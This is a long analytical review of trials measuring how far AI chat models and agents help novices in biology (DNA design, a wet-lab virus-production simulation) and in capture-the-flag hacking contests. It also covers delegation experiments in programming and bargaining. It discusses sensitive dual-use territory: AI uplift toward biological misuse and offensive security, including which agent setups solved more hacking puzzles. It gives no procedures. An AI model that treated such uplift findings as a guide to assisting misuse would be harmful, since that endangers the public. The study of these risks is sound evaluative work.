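One of these task sets has three coding problems from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to test AI agents on biology. One problem is to design pieces of DNA that join into a given sequence. Novices with models averaged 0.778 on it, against 0.167 for those with the internet alone, the largest gap in the trial. If the problem was marked pass or fail, those averages fit seven passes out of nine and one out of six, which adds up to the 15 people assigned to it. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but one or two more failures among the novices with models would have shrunk it considerably.

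Models also helped novices on a problem about programming a laboratory robot. Both groups scored zero on the remaining problem, a harder design task with no published method to follow. Consulting a model therefore helped most when the relevant knowledge was well documented and novices needed help turning it into code.

Liu and colleagues ran models as agents on the same three problems, with tools for running code. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same period as the trial, scored 0.96 on the DNA-joining problem and 0.39 on the problem where all the novices scored zero. These scores are weaker evidence for delegation than they appear, because Liu and colleagues gave partial credit and left out attempts that a model refused. Claude Sonnet 4 may have scored 0.39 without ever fully solving the problem. Biologists with programming experience, working without AI, averaged 0.22 on that problem under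 the same marking.

In a small experiment in the same paper, a person could help the model without understanding the biology. A human assistant gave o4-mini-high the instructions for a standard procedure, photographs of a laboratory robot, and the locations of the materials. The assistant then ran the model's program and sent back any error messages, without correcting the program. All three attempts worked. The model did better this way than in the benchmark's simulated version, perhaps because there it did not always test its programs, even though it had the software to do so. A scaffold could replace the assistant here, but the agent would still have to run the test.

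Models did not help novices on the other "agentic" task set, a long design exercise in virology. Novices with the internet averaged 0.582 and those with models averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups started with the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants had to understand the method but not find it. If so, models were most useful for finding information that novices lacked. Assisted novices' scores also fell slightly over time, so spending longer with the models did not help.

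Comparing these novices with models alone is particularly difficult. The models had web access and other tools but were not given the paper, although they consistently found the relevant literature. In the last part, the human participants' instructions left out a requirement worth three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. They also scored each refusal by a model as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The average can therefore be far from every model's own score. For example, if two models score 0.7 and two refuse everything, the average is 0.35.

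Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on what the score is for. A zero makes sense for measuring what a novice gets if she delegates to one model and stops when it refuses. It underestimates what she could get by switching to a model that would do the task, and it doesn't measure what the refusing model can do.

The best agent that Liu and colleagues had tested by 2026 scored 0.78 on the problem where every novice had scored zero. Three other recent models refused every attempt at it, while some refused almost nothing. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore produce a larger gain on such a problem or none at all, depending on which models the novices had.

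## Novices using chat models in a laboratory

In the computer-based trial, a novice could finish a task by typing. Laboratory work also requires someone to measure liquids, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and a chat model can only give advice on these tasks. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, tested how much that advice helps by giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

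Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the results.

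The trial had five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure themselves and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

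Participants consulted the models and did all the physical work themselves. A chat model can't do that work, so the trial has no score for a model working alone. It measures how much the models helped participants, but it can't directly show whether participants with a model did worse than the model would have done alone.

### Few people finished in either group

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA into a set design, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

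| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells growing | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. So few people finished that one or two chance successes could have changed which group did better. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but little evidence against a modest one.

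The trial affected how experts saw the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once respondents had seen the trial's result and one another's predictions, though some of that agreement may have come from reading the other predictions. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

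The smaller measures mostly favour AI. People with AI succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. They also succeeded at it more often, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 63%). The significant result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

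Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 steps. This result is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few persistent people can raise the figures for several steps at once. Still, the pattern is consistent with the AI helping people start tasks more than it helps them finish.

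### Practice with the models

Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI models, which was short preparation for eight weeks of unfamiliar work. The course used generic examples and covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented answers. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well.

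If so, the people who used the models most might have been expected to do best, but neither the amount of text nor the number of uploaded images predicted success. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Hong and colleagues could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. Even there, the estimate for text is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Some people may also have used the models more because they were struggling, since someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. The finding is evidence against simply telling novices to use AI more, but it doesn't show that skill with AI is useless.

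Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. That figure may be too high because the upload records covered the OpenAI and Google models but not Anthropic's, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would be counted as having sent none.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group lowered their rating of how much AI had helped them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

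### Where 77 people stopped

Participants in the DNA assembly task had to choose the right components from a bank, choose a method for joining them, and then do the work at the bench. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of those requested the right components, but only 12 completed the task. This initially looked like clear evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle, because 44 people seemed to have known what to use but failed at the bench.

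*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, greatly reduces that number. Many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right components, and four of those had chosen the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

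| Where people stopped | Number | What an agent could have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Before requesting any materials | 17 | Finding a procedure and drawing up the request |
| Choosing the components | 27 | The whole choice |
| Choosing the method | 4 | The whole choice |
| At the bench, with a workable plan | 17 | Advice only |

Of the 65 failures, 31 came at the two planning choices and only 17 clearly came from bench work. 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

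The new coding also has a weakness, because it relies on the last attempt. If a novice began with the right components, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones, it records a planning failure. Poor technique would have caused that bad choice, because the novice would have taken a clumsy attempt as proof that the plan was wrong. The counts also show where people stopped, but not why. A wrong component could come from a bad answer by the model, a briefing error, or the novice's rejection of a right answer.

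Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials for this task. These errors complicate the argument for delegation. If a model would have chosen wrongly by itself, a novice who followed its advice did no worse than the model would have done alone, and an agent built on the same model might have made the same mistake. An agent would have had an advantage only if its tools let it test and correct the choice. That was at least possible here, because the choice was computational and agents can operate the biological software it requires.

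### How many more could have finished

If an agent had given all 60 people who requested materials the right components and method, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who planned correctly, about 25 would have finished (60 × 12/29) instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would have risen from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% for people who had only the internet.

This is a rough upper limit, partly because the people who planned well were probably also better than average at lab work. In Hong and colleagues' data, nine of the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production. About four would have done so if success at one had nothing to do with success at the other. Careful or persistent people seem to have done well at everything, so giving the others a correct plan would probably have produced fewer than 25 successes. Rodriguez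 and colleagues also present their estimate as an upper limit, writing that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%".

Assuming perfect planning is also generous. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. This benchmark is separate from the LAB-Bench questions in the computer-based trial. Each agent saw the evidence that a laboratory had at the time and had to decide what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on what the laboratory decided. Agents would probably do better on the task in the trial, because choosing from a fixed bank of components is less open-ended. But the researchers also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An expert can give such a hint, but a novice would rarely know that the agent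 needed one.

Because the estimate is based on only 29 people, the true success rate at the bench could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 59%, which would mean between 15 and 36 successes among the 60.

25 is not a strict upper limit on what an agent could do, either. Someone who had the right plan on the first day would have had more weeks to practice at the bench. An agent might also have noticed from a photograph or a measurement that an attempt was failing, and suggested a fix. The calculation also leaves out the 17 people who never requested anything. An agent might have got some of them started, but not all, because some were probably among the 13 people in the AI group who left early or missed too many sessions.

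### Better advice or delegation

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial, so the trial's results were becoming dated before anyone had analysed them.

These improvements make the trial less reassuring about current AI, but they also weaken the case for delegation itself. If a chat model names the right components in reply to a vague question, a novice who follows its answer avoids the mistake that stopped 27 people, without needing an agent. If a new trial gave novices agents from 2026 and many more of them succeeded, much of the gain might come from the better model rather than from delegation. To measure how much, the trial would need another group that used the same model by chat.

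The notebooks do suggest that delegation might help novices choose the right components. Of the 27 people who used the wrong components, 23 had also requested the right ones. Some may have ordered much of the bank in case they needed it, and others may have collected different answers from different models. An agent that returned one checked list would have left them less to decide. A better chat model might have had the same effect by giving the right answer every time, but only for people who stopped asking once they had it.

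The evidence about 2026 models concerns the quality of their advice, and novices can still misuse good advice. Hong and colleagues caution that their 2025 results may not apply to models with additional scaffolding and tools.

### How much practice the bench requires

Novices who get a better plan from a chat model or an agent still have to do the physical work. Seventeen people had a workable plan and failed anyway. Researchers disagree about how far such failures protect against misuse. Their dispute is about *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

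Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that skill is often a bigger barrier in biology than knowledge. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had no laboratory experience. If they are right, an agent that plans perfectly still leaves the hardest part to its user. YouTube's popularity in Active Site's trial fits this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text.

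In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years by their estimate, and they accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier. Their argument also depends on the claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

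Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about what someone working alone could do, because most of those students had teachers and could copy the people around them.

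Active Site's participants had no such help, which makes the trial a better test of the claim. Of those with only the internet, 78% learned to measure small volumes accurately and 55% kept cells growing to the required standard. The second figure surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The reanalysis reclassified 27 of the apparent bench failures as planning failures, so the low success rate in DNA assembly also looks less like a failure of manual skill. But few people in either group produced the virus. The results fit a range of difficulty better than a single barrier that is either high or low. Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and the SecureBio essay, so the two are not independent, though the notebook counts do not depend on the essay's argument.

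The trial does not show how long the limit lasts. Eight weeks is a short time to learn a trade, and a determined person could continue for longer. But Active Site also removed much of the difficulty by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting participants attempt the tasks separately. Nobody had to obtain supplies or carry one result through a complete project. A novice who delegated the planning to an agent would still have to do both.

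Automation could eventually take over some of the bench work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn a written request into an experiment and direct the instruments that perform it. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, stepped in when equipment failed, and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without living cells, and did not test what novices could do with the system.

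## A hacking competition with assisted teams and autonomous agents

A hacking competition, unlike laboratory work, takes place entirely on a computer, so autonomous agents and people with an AI assistant can attempt the same problems. Tang and colleagues compared the two at a university contest and published the results in February 2026.

In a *capture-the-flag* contest, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in each computer security puzzle, such as an encrypted message or a damaged file. A contestant who finds the flag enters it on the contest website, which accepts or rejects it. Contestants can therefore tell that a solution worked even if they have no idea why.

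The organisers also write the brief. Each puzzle comes with a description and the necessary files, so a contestant can delegate the whole task by copying them to the agent. In the delegation formula, s·A·d, this puts both s (the chance of an adequate brief) and d (the chance of recognising a right result) close to 1, even for a novice, so success depends almost entirely on A, the agent's own ability. A contest is about as favourable to delegation as a technical task can be. We could therefore infer little about the treasurer's chart from a good result, but a bad one would be strong evidence against the view that delegation removes the human bottleneck.

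### The contest and the assistant

The contest lasted 24 hours and had 95 entrants, 41 of whom joined the study. Its 17 puzzles were new, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Nine easy puzzles were worth 300 points each, six medium ones 500 and two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

Most of the 41 participants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. 22 of them rated themselves as having little or no knowledge of the subjects the competition covered. They could all use a chat assistant built by Tang and colleagues. It offered three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5) and could search a collection of reference documents. Participants submitted the flags themselves. The researchers recorded 2,299 messages from 38 people and labelled what happened in them.

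### Delegating in a chat window

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine solutions together with it. During the contest, they most often pasted in the whole puzzle with a short instruction such as "solve this". They made 210 such requests, compared with 188 that handed over only part of a puzzle.

Tang and colleagues write that teams delegated larger pieces of work as the contest went on, but their appendix shows that this was true mainly of lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience. Such a person might first ask which command would produce a particular output, and later ask what to try next. Higher-scoring teams instead started by pasting in whole puzzles, apparently to collect the easy points, and then divided the remaining puzzles into smaller tasks. The puzzles may explain part of this difference,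 since the ones left at the end are usually the hardest, and a novice facing a hard puzzle may not know enough to ask a more specific question.

The assistant helped experienced users more. Among tasks whose outcome was clear from the conversation, people with more AI experience succeeded at 62% and people with less succeeded at 27%. The experienced group used recognised prompting techniques about three times as often, and the inexperienced group ran into more AI errors. These rates are approximate because the outcome was unclear for a third of the tasks that visibly ended, and one researcher did all the labelling.

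An expert who had written some of the puzzles reviewed six of the conversations and concluded that knowledge of security helped in two ways. Knowledgeable contestants steered the assistant towards a sensible approach by telling it what they suspected, and they chose which outputs and error messages to pass on. Contestants without that knowledge left out necessary details at the start and then spent a long time on a solution that could not work. Both failures are briefing errors, and the second happened mid-task, when an agent would have been reading the output itself.

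One team's conversations show how much adding its own knowledge mattered. On a very hard puzzle involving unfamiliar hardware, the team included what it knew in its requests and solved the whole first part, getting further than any of the agents. On an easier programming puzzle, it pasted in only the description and did no better than the agents.

### Answer shopping

Some contestants who got a wrong answer simply asked again. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine, because each request takes almost no effort and might produce the right answer. Among the lowest-scoring teams and those with the least security knowledge, 23% of requests to solve a whole puzzle led to another request to solve the same one.

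Retrying works best when the attempts are independent, but these contestants repeated their requests in the same conversation without adding information, so the earlier failed attempt was still in the model's context. Starting a new conversation each time would have made the attempts more independent.

Tang and colleagues report that answer shopping succeeded 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for inexperienced users. But their appendix defines the 13% as the share of these cases that ended in failure, which would mean that answer shopping usually succeeded. Even if 13% is the success rate, it doesn't show that asking again hurt anyone's chances. People ask again when the first answer has failed, so these puzzles were harder to begin with.

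### People doing the scaffold's job

Most participants had said they would want to understand the AI's commands before running them, but in the contest they usually ran them straight away. The median time between the assistant's suggestion and the participant's report of the output was 23 seconds, and participants almost never rejected a command after reading it. This was true of experts as well as novices. The expert reviewer described the person in these exchanges as an interface between the AI and the computer.

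The novices who pasted in whole puzzles had delegated the thinking, but they were still doing the job of a scaffold, the software that lets a model act for itself. They did it more slowly and less reliably than the software would have. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if they gave the same puzzles to an agent.

### Twelve agents on the same puzzles

Tang and colleagues tested four agents with each of the three Claude models that contestants could use. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. Academic researchers built the NYU agent and Cybench for capture-the-flag puzzles. The fourth was a proprietary security agent that had done well in an earlier contest for AI systems. Each agent had up to three attempts at every puzzle, with a spending limit.

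| Puzzles solved, out of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, the same as the third-place team.

The best agent reached its final score in about four hours of running time, roughly a fifth of the time the human teams had, and cost $96.32 in model fees (another passage in the paper gives $95.32). The four hours seem to leave out most of the time it spent on puzzles it never solved, since its average time per puzzle implies nearly 15 hours for all 17. The fee appears to include the unsolved puzzles, and it is low enough that most contestants could have afforded such an agent.

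Most of the agents were much less impressive. The solve rates for individual puzzles imply that the average human team solved about four of the 17 puzzles, while the 12 combinations of agent and model averaged between five and six. More than half of the entrants were outside the study, and the researchers did not record how they used AI, so the human figure is not purely a score for assisted teams. The contest therefore shows that a good agent can beat most teams, but not exactly how far assisted people fell below the model they were using.

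Both the scaffold and the model limited what an agent could do. With Sonnet 4.5, changing the scaffold raised the number of solved puzzles from 3 to 12. The two better scaffolds let the model use an ordinary command line, install the tools it needed and plan over many steps. The two worse ones restricted it to a fixed set of tools or to unfamiliar custom commands. The NYU agent, for example, failed on puzzles that required a continuing exchange with a website because its network tool could not sustain one.

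With the proprietary scaffold, changing the model from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 also raised the number from three to 12. The ranges for the model and the scaffold are identical, so the table fits the simpler explanation that an agent needs both to be good, though Tang and colleagues call the model the dominant bottleneck. Haiku 3.5 also had a smaller spending limit, which may account for some of its low scores.

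Some agents failed in the same way as the novices. On the programming puzzle, Claude Code wrote a solution that didn't work, then kept rewording the same solution until it ran out of time. It had misunderstood the description, and nothing it observed corrected the mistake.

### What a novice would have had to do

Tang and colleagues ran three of the agents, and the developers of the proprietary agent ran their own, so no novice used any of them. The researchers put the puzzles into a form the agents could read, set the spending limits and arranged the repeat attempts. For Claude Code, they wrote six versions of the instructions and reported the results of the best one. The study is therefore good evidence for A, but it does not measure how well a novice would do with these agents.

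A novice would first have to choose an agent. Someone looking for a tool made for hacking contests might have picked Cybench, which solved three puzzles, while a general coding agent with the same model solved 11. The novice would then have to install the agent, give it the files and notice when it was stuck.

There is also some reason to think a novice could have come close to the agents' scores. The best agent's developers say they told it only to "solve the challenge" and gave it the description and files. Contestants most often typed almost the same thing into the chat assistant. Tang and colleagues blame the contestants' results on poor prompts and missing context, but the best agent started with an equally bare prompt and could find the missing context by opening files and running programs. Its developers had also built in general instructions to plan ahead, which any user would get.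 If this account is right, novices' vague requests were a serious problem mainly because the chat assistant could not find the missing context itself.

The developers later let a person watch the agent's progress and step in on the five puzzles it had failed. The agent then solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. On one of the two, someone experienced in the relevant kind of analysis stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that its computer could not display, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it read more of the code. A novice could perhaps have supplied the file after reading an error message, but would have been less likely to know that running the program was unnecessary. The agent also got another attempt at each puzzle, and the developers did not test whether it would have solved any of them on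 that attempt without help.

### People with little security knowledge who did well

Some participants with little security knowledge did well with the chat assistant. Of those who rated their security knowledge as low but their AI experience as high, 64% achieved middling or high scores and 91% solved more than one puzzle. Of those who rated both as low, 85% solved one puzzle or none. This suggests that skill in using AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge, and that novices do not always need an agent to get useful results.

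However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security puzzles people had previously solved with AI, and the "high" group had each solved more than five. These people rated their knowledge as low, but they had practised the same kind of task with the same kind of help, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who are merely good at using chatbots.

The size of the group with low security knowledge and high AI experience is also unclear. The percentages fit seven and ten people out of 11, but the paper's other counts allow for at most three people in the group.

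User 21, a participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects, came second among the complete beginners by treating the assistant as a teacher, asking it a series of questions and using the answers to set it better tasks. User 21 later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask. An agent might have removed that difficulty, but User 21 would also have lost the chance to learn from the assistant.

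A separate case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), did give a beginner an agent. It followed a computer science student with no experience of hacking contests as she learned to use an open-source security agent over almost a year. After practising on beginners' puzzles, she attempted five puzzles from a national competition in Austria. The researchers compared her with people who had tried the same five and answered a survey.

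| Puzzle | Survey respondents who solved it | Hours spent (respondents' average; beginner) | Attempts (respondents' average; beginner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback service | 16 of 18 | 1.8; 7 | 4.4; 19 |
| Web application | 7 of 7 | 0.8; 1 | 1.7; 5 |
| Encoded text message | 10 of 10 | 2.3; 1 | 2.7; 5 |
| Encrypted messenger | 1 of 4 | 3.3; 10 (unsolved) | 2.3; 20 |
| Countdown program | 2 of 4 | 7.7; 4 | 5; 10 |

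She solved four of the five, and most of the respondents who tried the one she failed also failed it. On every puzzle, she made more attempts than the average respondent but spent less time on each. One would expect this pattern if the agent made it easy to try again and the flag made it easy to know when to stop. On the feedback service, she still had to do a calculation by hand because the agent could not operate a standard debugging tool correctly.

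She had about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems, so she was not a typical novice, and Schachner and Wachter warn that her quick progress may reflect those skills. She was also one of the two authors. The survey respondents were volunteers who reported their own times from memory, and only four attempted each of the two hardest puzzles. Most respondents also used AI in some form, so the comparison is not between people with AI and people without it. The researchers never ran the agent alone on the same puzzles, so we don't know whether it would have done better, worse or equally well without her.

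### Hack The Box's larger contests

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, has data on far more people. In November 2025, its NeuroGrid contest compared teams that used AI with human-only teams on the same 36 puzzles. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026), teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best team with AI solved 32.

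AI therefore seems to have made a bigger difference lower in the rankings, which fits the idea that weaker contestants have more to gain from it. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a team that can set up an agent for a contest may be more skilled than an average human-only team. The top 5% of each group are probably closer in skill, so the smaller advantage among them may partly reflect a fairer comparison.

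It is also hard to tell how much the people on the AI teams did. Hack The Box describes the contest both as a study of AI-augmented teams and as a "benchmark of agentic AI and human performance", while Tang and colleagues call it AI-only. The comparison has no separate group of novices, and no score for an agent working alone to compare with the score of people using that agent.

At another of the company's contests, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account set aside for an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box accepts that this doesn't show the agents caused the high scores. The pattern does suggest that, in mid-2026, experts were still quicker than novices to adopt agents. The count covers only designated accounts,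 so it misses anyone who ran an agent under their own name.

### Trials that compare chat with an agent

None of the contests randomly assigned people to a chat model or an agent. At least three experiments in other fields did, but none of them concerns misuse, and the two on programming recruited people who could already program.

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, and with OpenHands, an agent. Each student used both, in random order. They solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent, a statistically significant difference. On the tasks they got right, they worked for about 25 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, but the total time was similar because they had to wait for the agent.

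The students usually pasted the task description into both tools, much as the hacking contestants had done, so a better initial prompt probably doesn't explain the agent's advantage. With Copilot, students had to set up the software environment and run the code to find the faults, while the agent did most of this for them. But the students were used to Copilot and new to agents, which if anything should have favoured Copilot.

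Chen and colleagues chose problems from agent benchmarks that existing agents had failed to solve, so the students and the agent together did better than agents had done alone, which is the reverse of assisted underperformance. Most of the students had several years of programming experience and could tell the agent what was still wrong, which novices often could not. Copilot users could also choose among several models, while the agent always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial did not hold the model constant.

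In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computing students to an agent or a chatbot, both running on the same model, GPT-4.1, and asked them to build a variation of noughts and crosses as a web page. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Among students with the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a test of web programming built better games. Among students with the agent, low scorers did about as well as high scorers.

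This result is close to what the first view of delegation predicts, but the trial made the contrast larger than normal. The chatbot could not see the students' code, and Balepur and colleagues had instructed it to give only general examples of five lines or fewer. An ordinary chat model would have written the whole page on request. The task also suited an agent, because the requirements were complete and students could play the game to test it. Nearly all the students with the agent copied some of the requirements directly into their prompts.

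Agent users produced better code but understood it less. They scored much lower on questions about it, and those who had accepted the agent's changes without looking at them scored lowest. When everyone then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot, the agent users did not do much better than the others, even though they started with better code. Delegation can therefore give a novice a good result that is difficult to repair or build on without the agent.

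In the third experiment, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026, *Choose Your Agent*) recruited 243 members of the public online to play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. In one, an advisor suggested moves. In another, a coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, players could let a delegate make a move for them, with no chance to change it.

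Groups with the delegate captured 8.4 percentage points more of the possible gains than human-only groups in an earlier study. The increase was 0.6 points with the advisor and 2.6 with the coach. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to players ignoring or altering good advice, which they call a "human filter". If they are right, this is a clear case of delegation removing verification error.

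The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. The delegate's advantage over no AI was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the main tests did not compare the delegate directly with the advisor. Players had 60 seconds for each move, and the AI used about ten of them, leaving less time to consider the advisor's suggestions. Completed trades made with the advisor's help were almost as valuable as those made by the delegate (3.2 and 3.3 units of gain). Most of the difference came from moves that players made without AI, which were better in the delegate games for reasons that cannot be fully determined from the experiment.

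Players also disliked giving up control. When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the advisor and 19% the delegate. About a third never let the delegate make an offer for them. Even if delegation improves results, some novices will not use it unless they can see that it does. The instructions deliberately did not tell players that the AI was better at the game than people.

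Robotics offers a less direct comparison, because the trial measured how much Claude helped people and did not compare chat with agents. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in which eight employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. They were randomly assigned to two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Before the experiment, the company had checked whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the work alone. It could not even connect to the robot, so in this case people using the model achieved more than the model did alone.

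By June 2026, a newer model could do most of the tasks without the human teams. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Project Fetch*, gave the robot to Claude Opus 4.7 running as an agent. It took under ten minutes on four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that had not. Its speed shows how much the model had improved, but no team of novices worked with Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't measure how much delegation adds.

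A researcher still had to connect a laptop to the robot, type the first instruction, approve the agent's commands and tell it when to go on to the next task. A person who knew nothing about robots could probably have done all of that except write the instruction. The agent failed at the last task, writing a program that would bring the ball back. The human teams had failed at that too, but with a handheld controller and some practice, they could steer the robot well enough to nudge the ball back.

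## What happens when inexperienced people use agents

In the hacking and programming studies, experts ran most of the agents or the users could already program. Other researchers have watched newcomers give agents everyday jobs, such as planning a holiday or emailing a professor. Most of these studies did not score the finished work against a correct answer, so they can't show how close people came to the score the agent gets alone, but they do show where delegation goes wrong.

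Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to think aloud while using two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each participant attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were feasible, and participants generally completed them. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show whether the agents helped.

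In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied 20 computer science undergraduates who knew chatbots well but were largely new to delegating tasks to AI agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. They completed five tasks using made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

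| Task | Seemed successful | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

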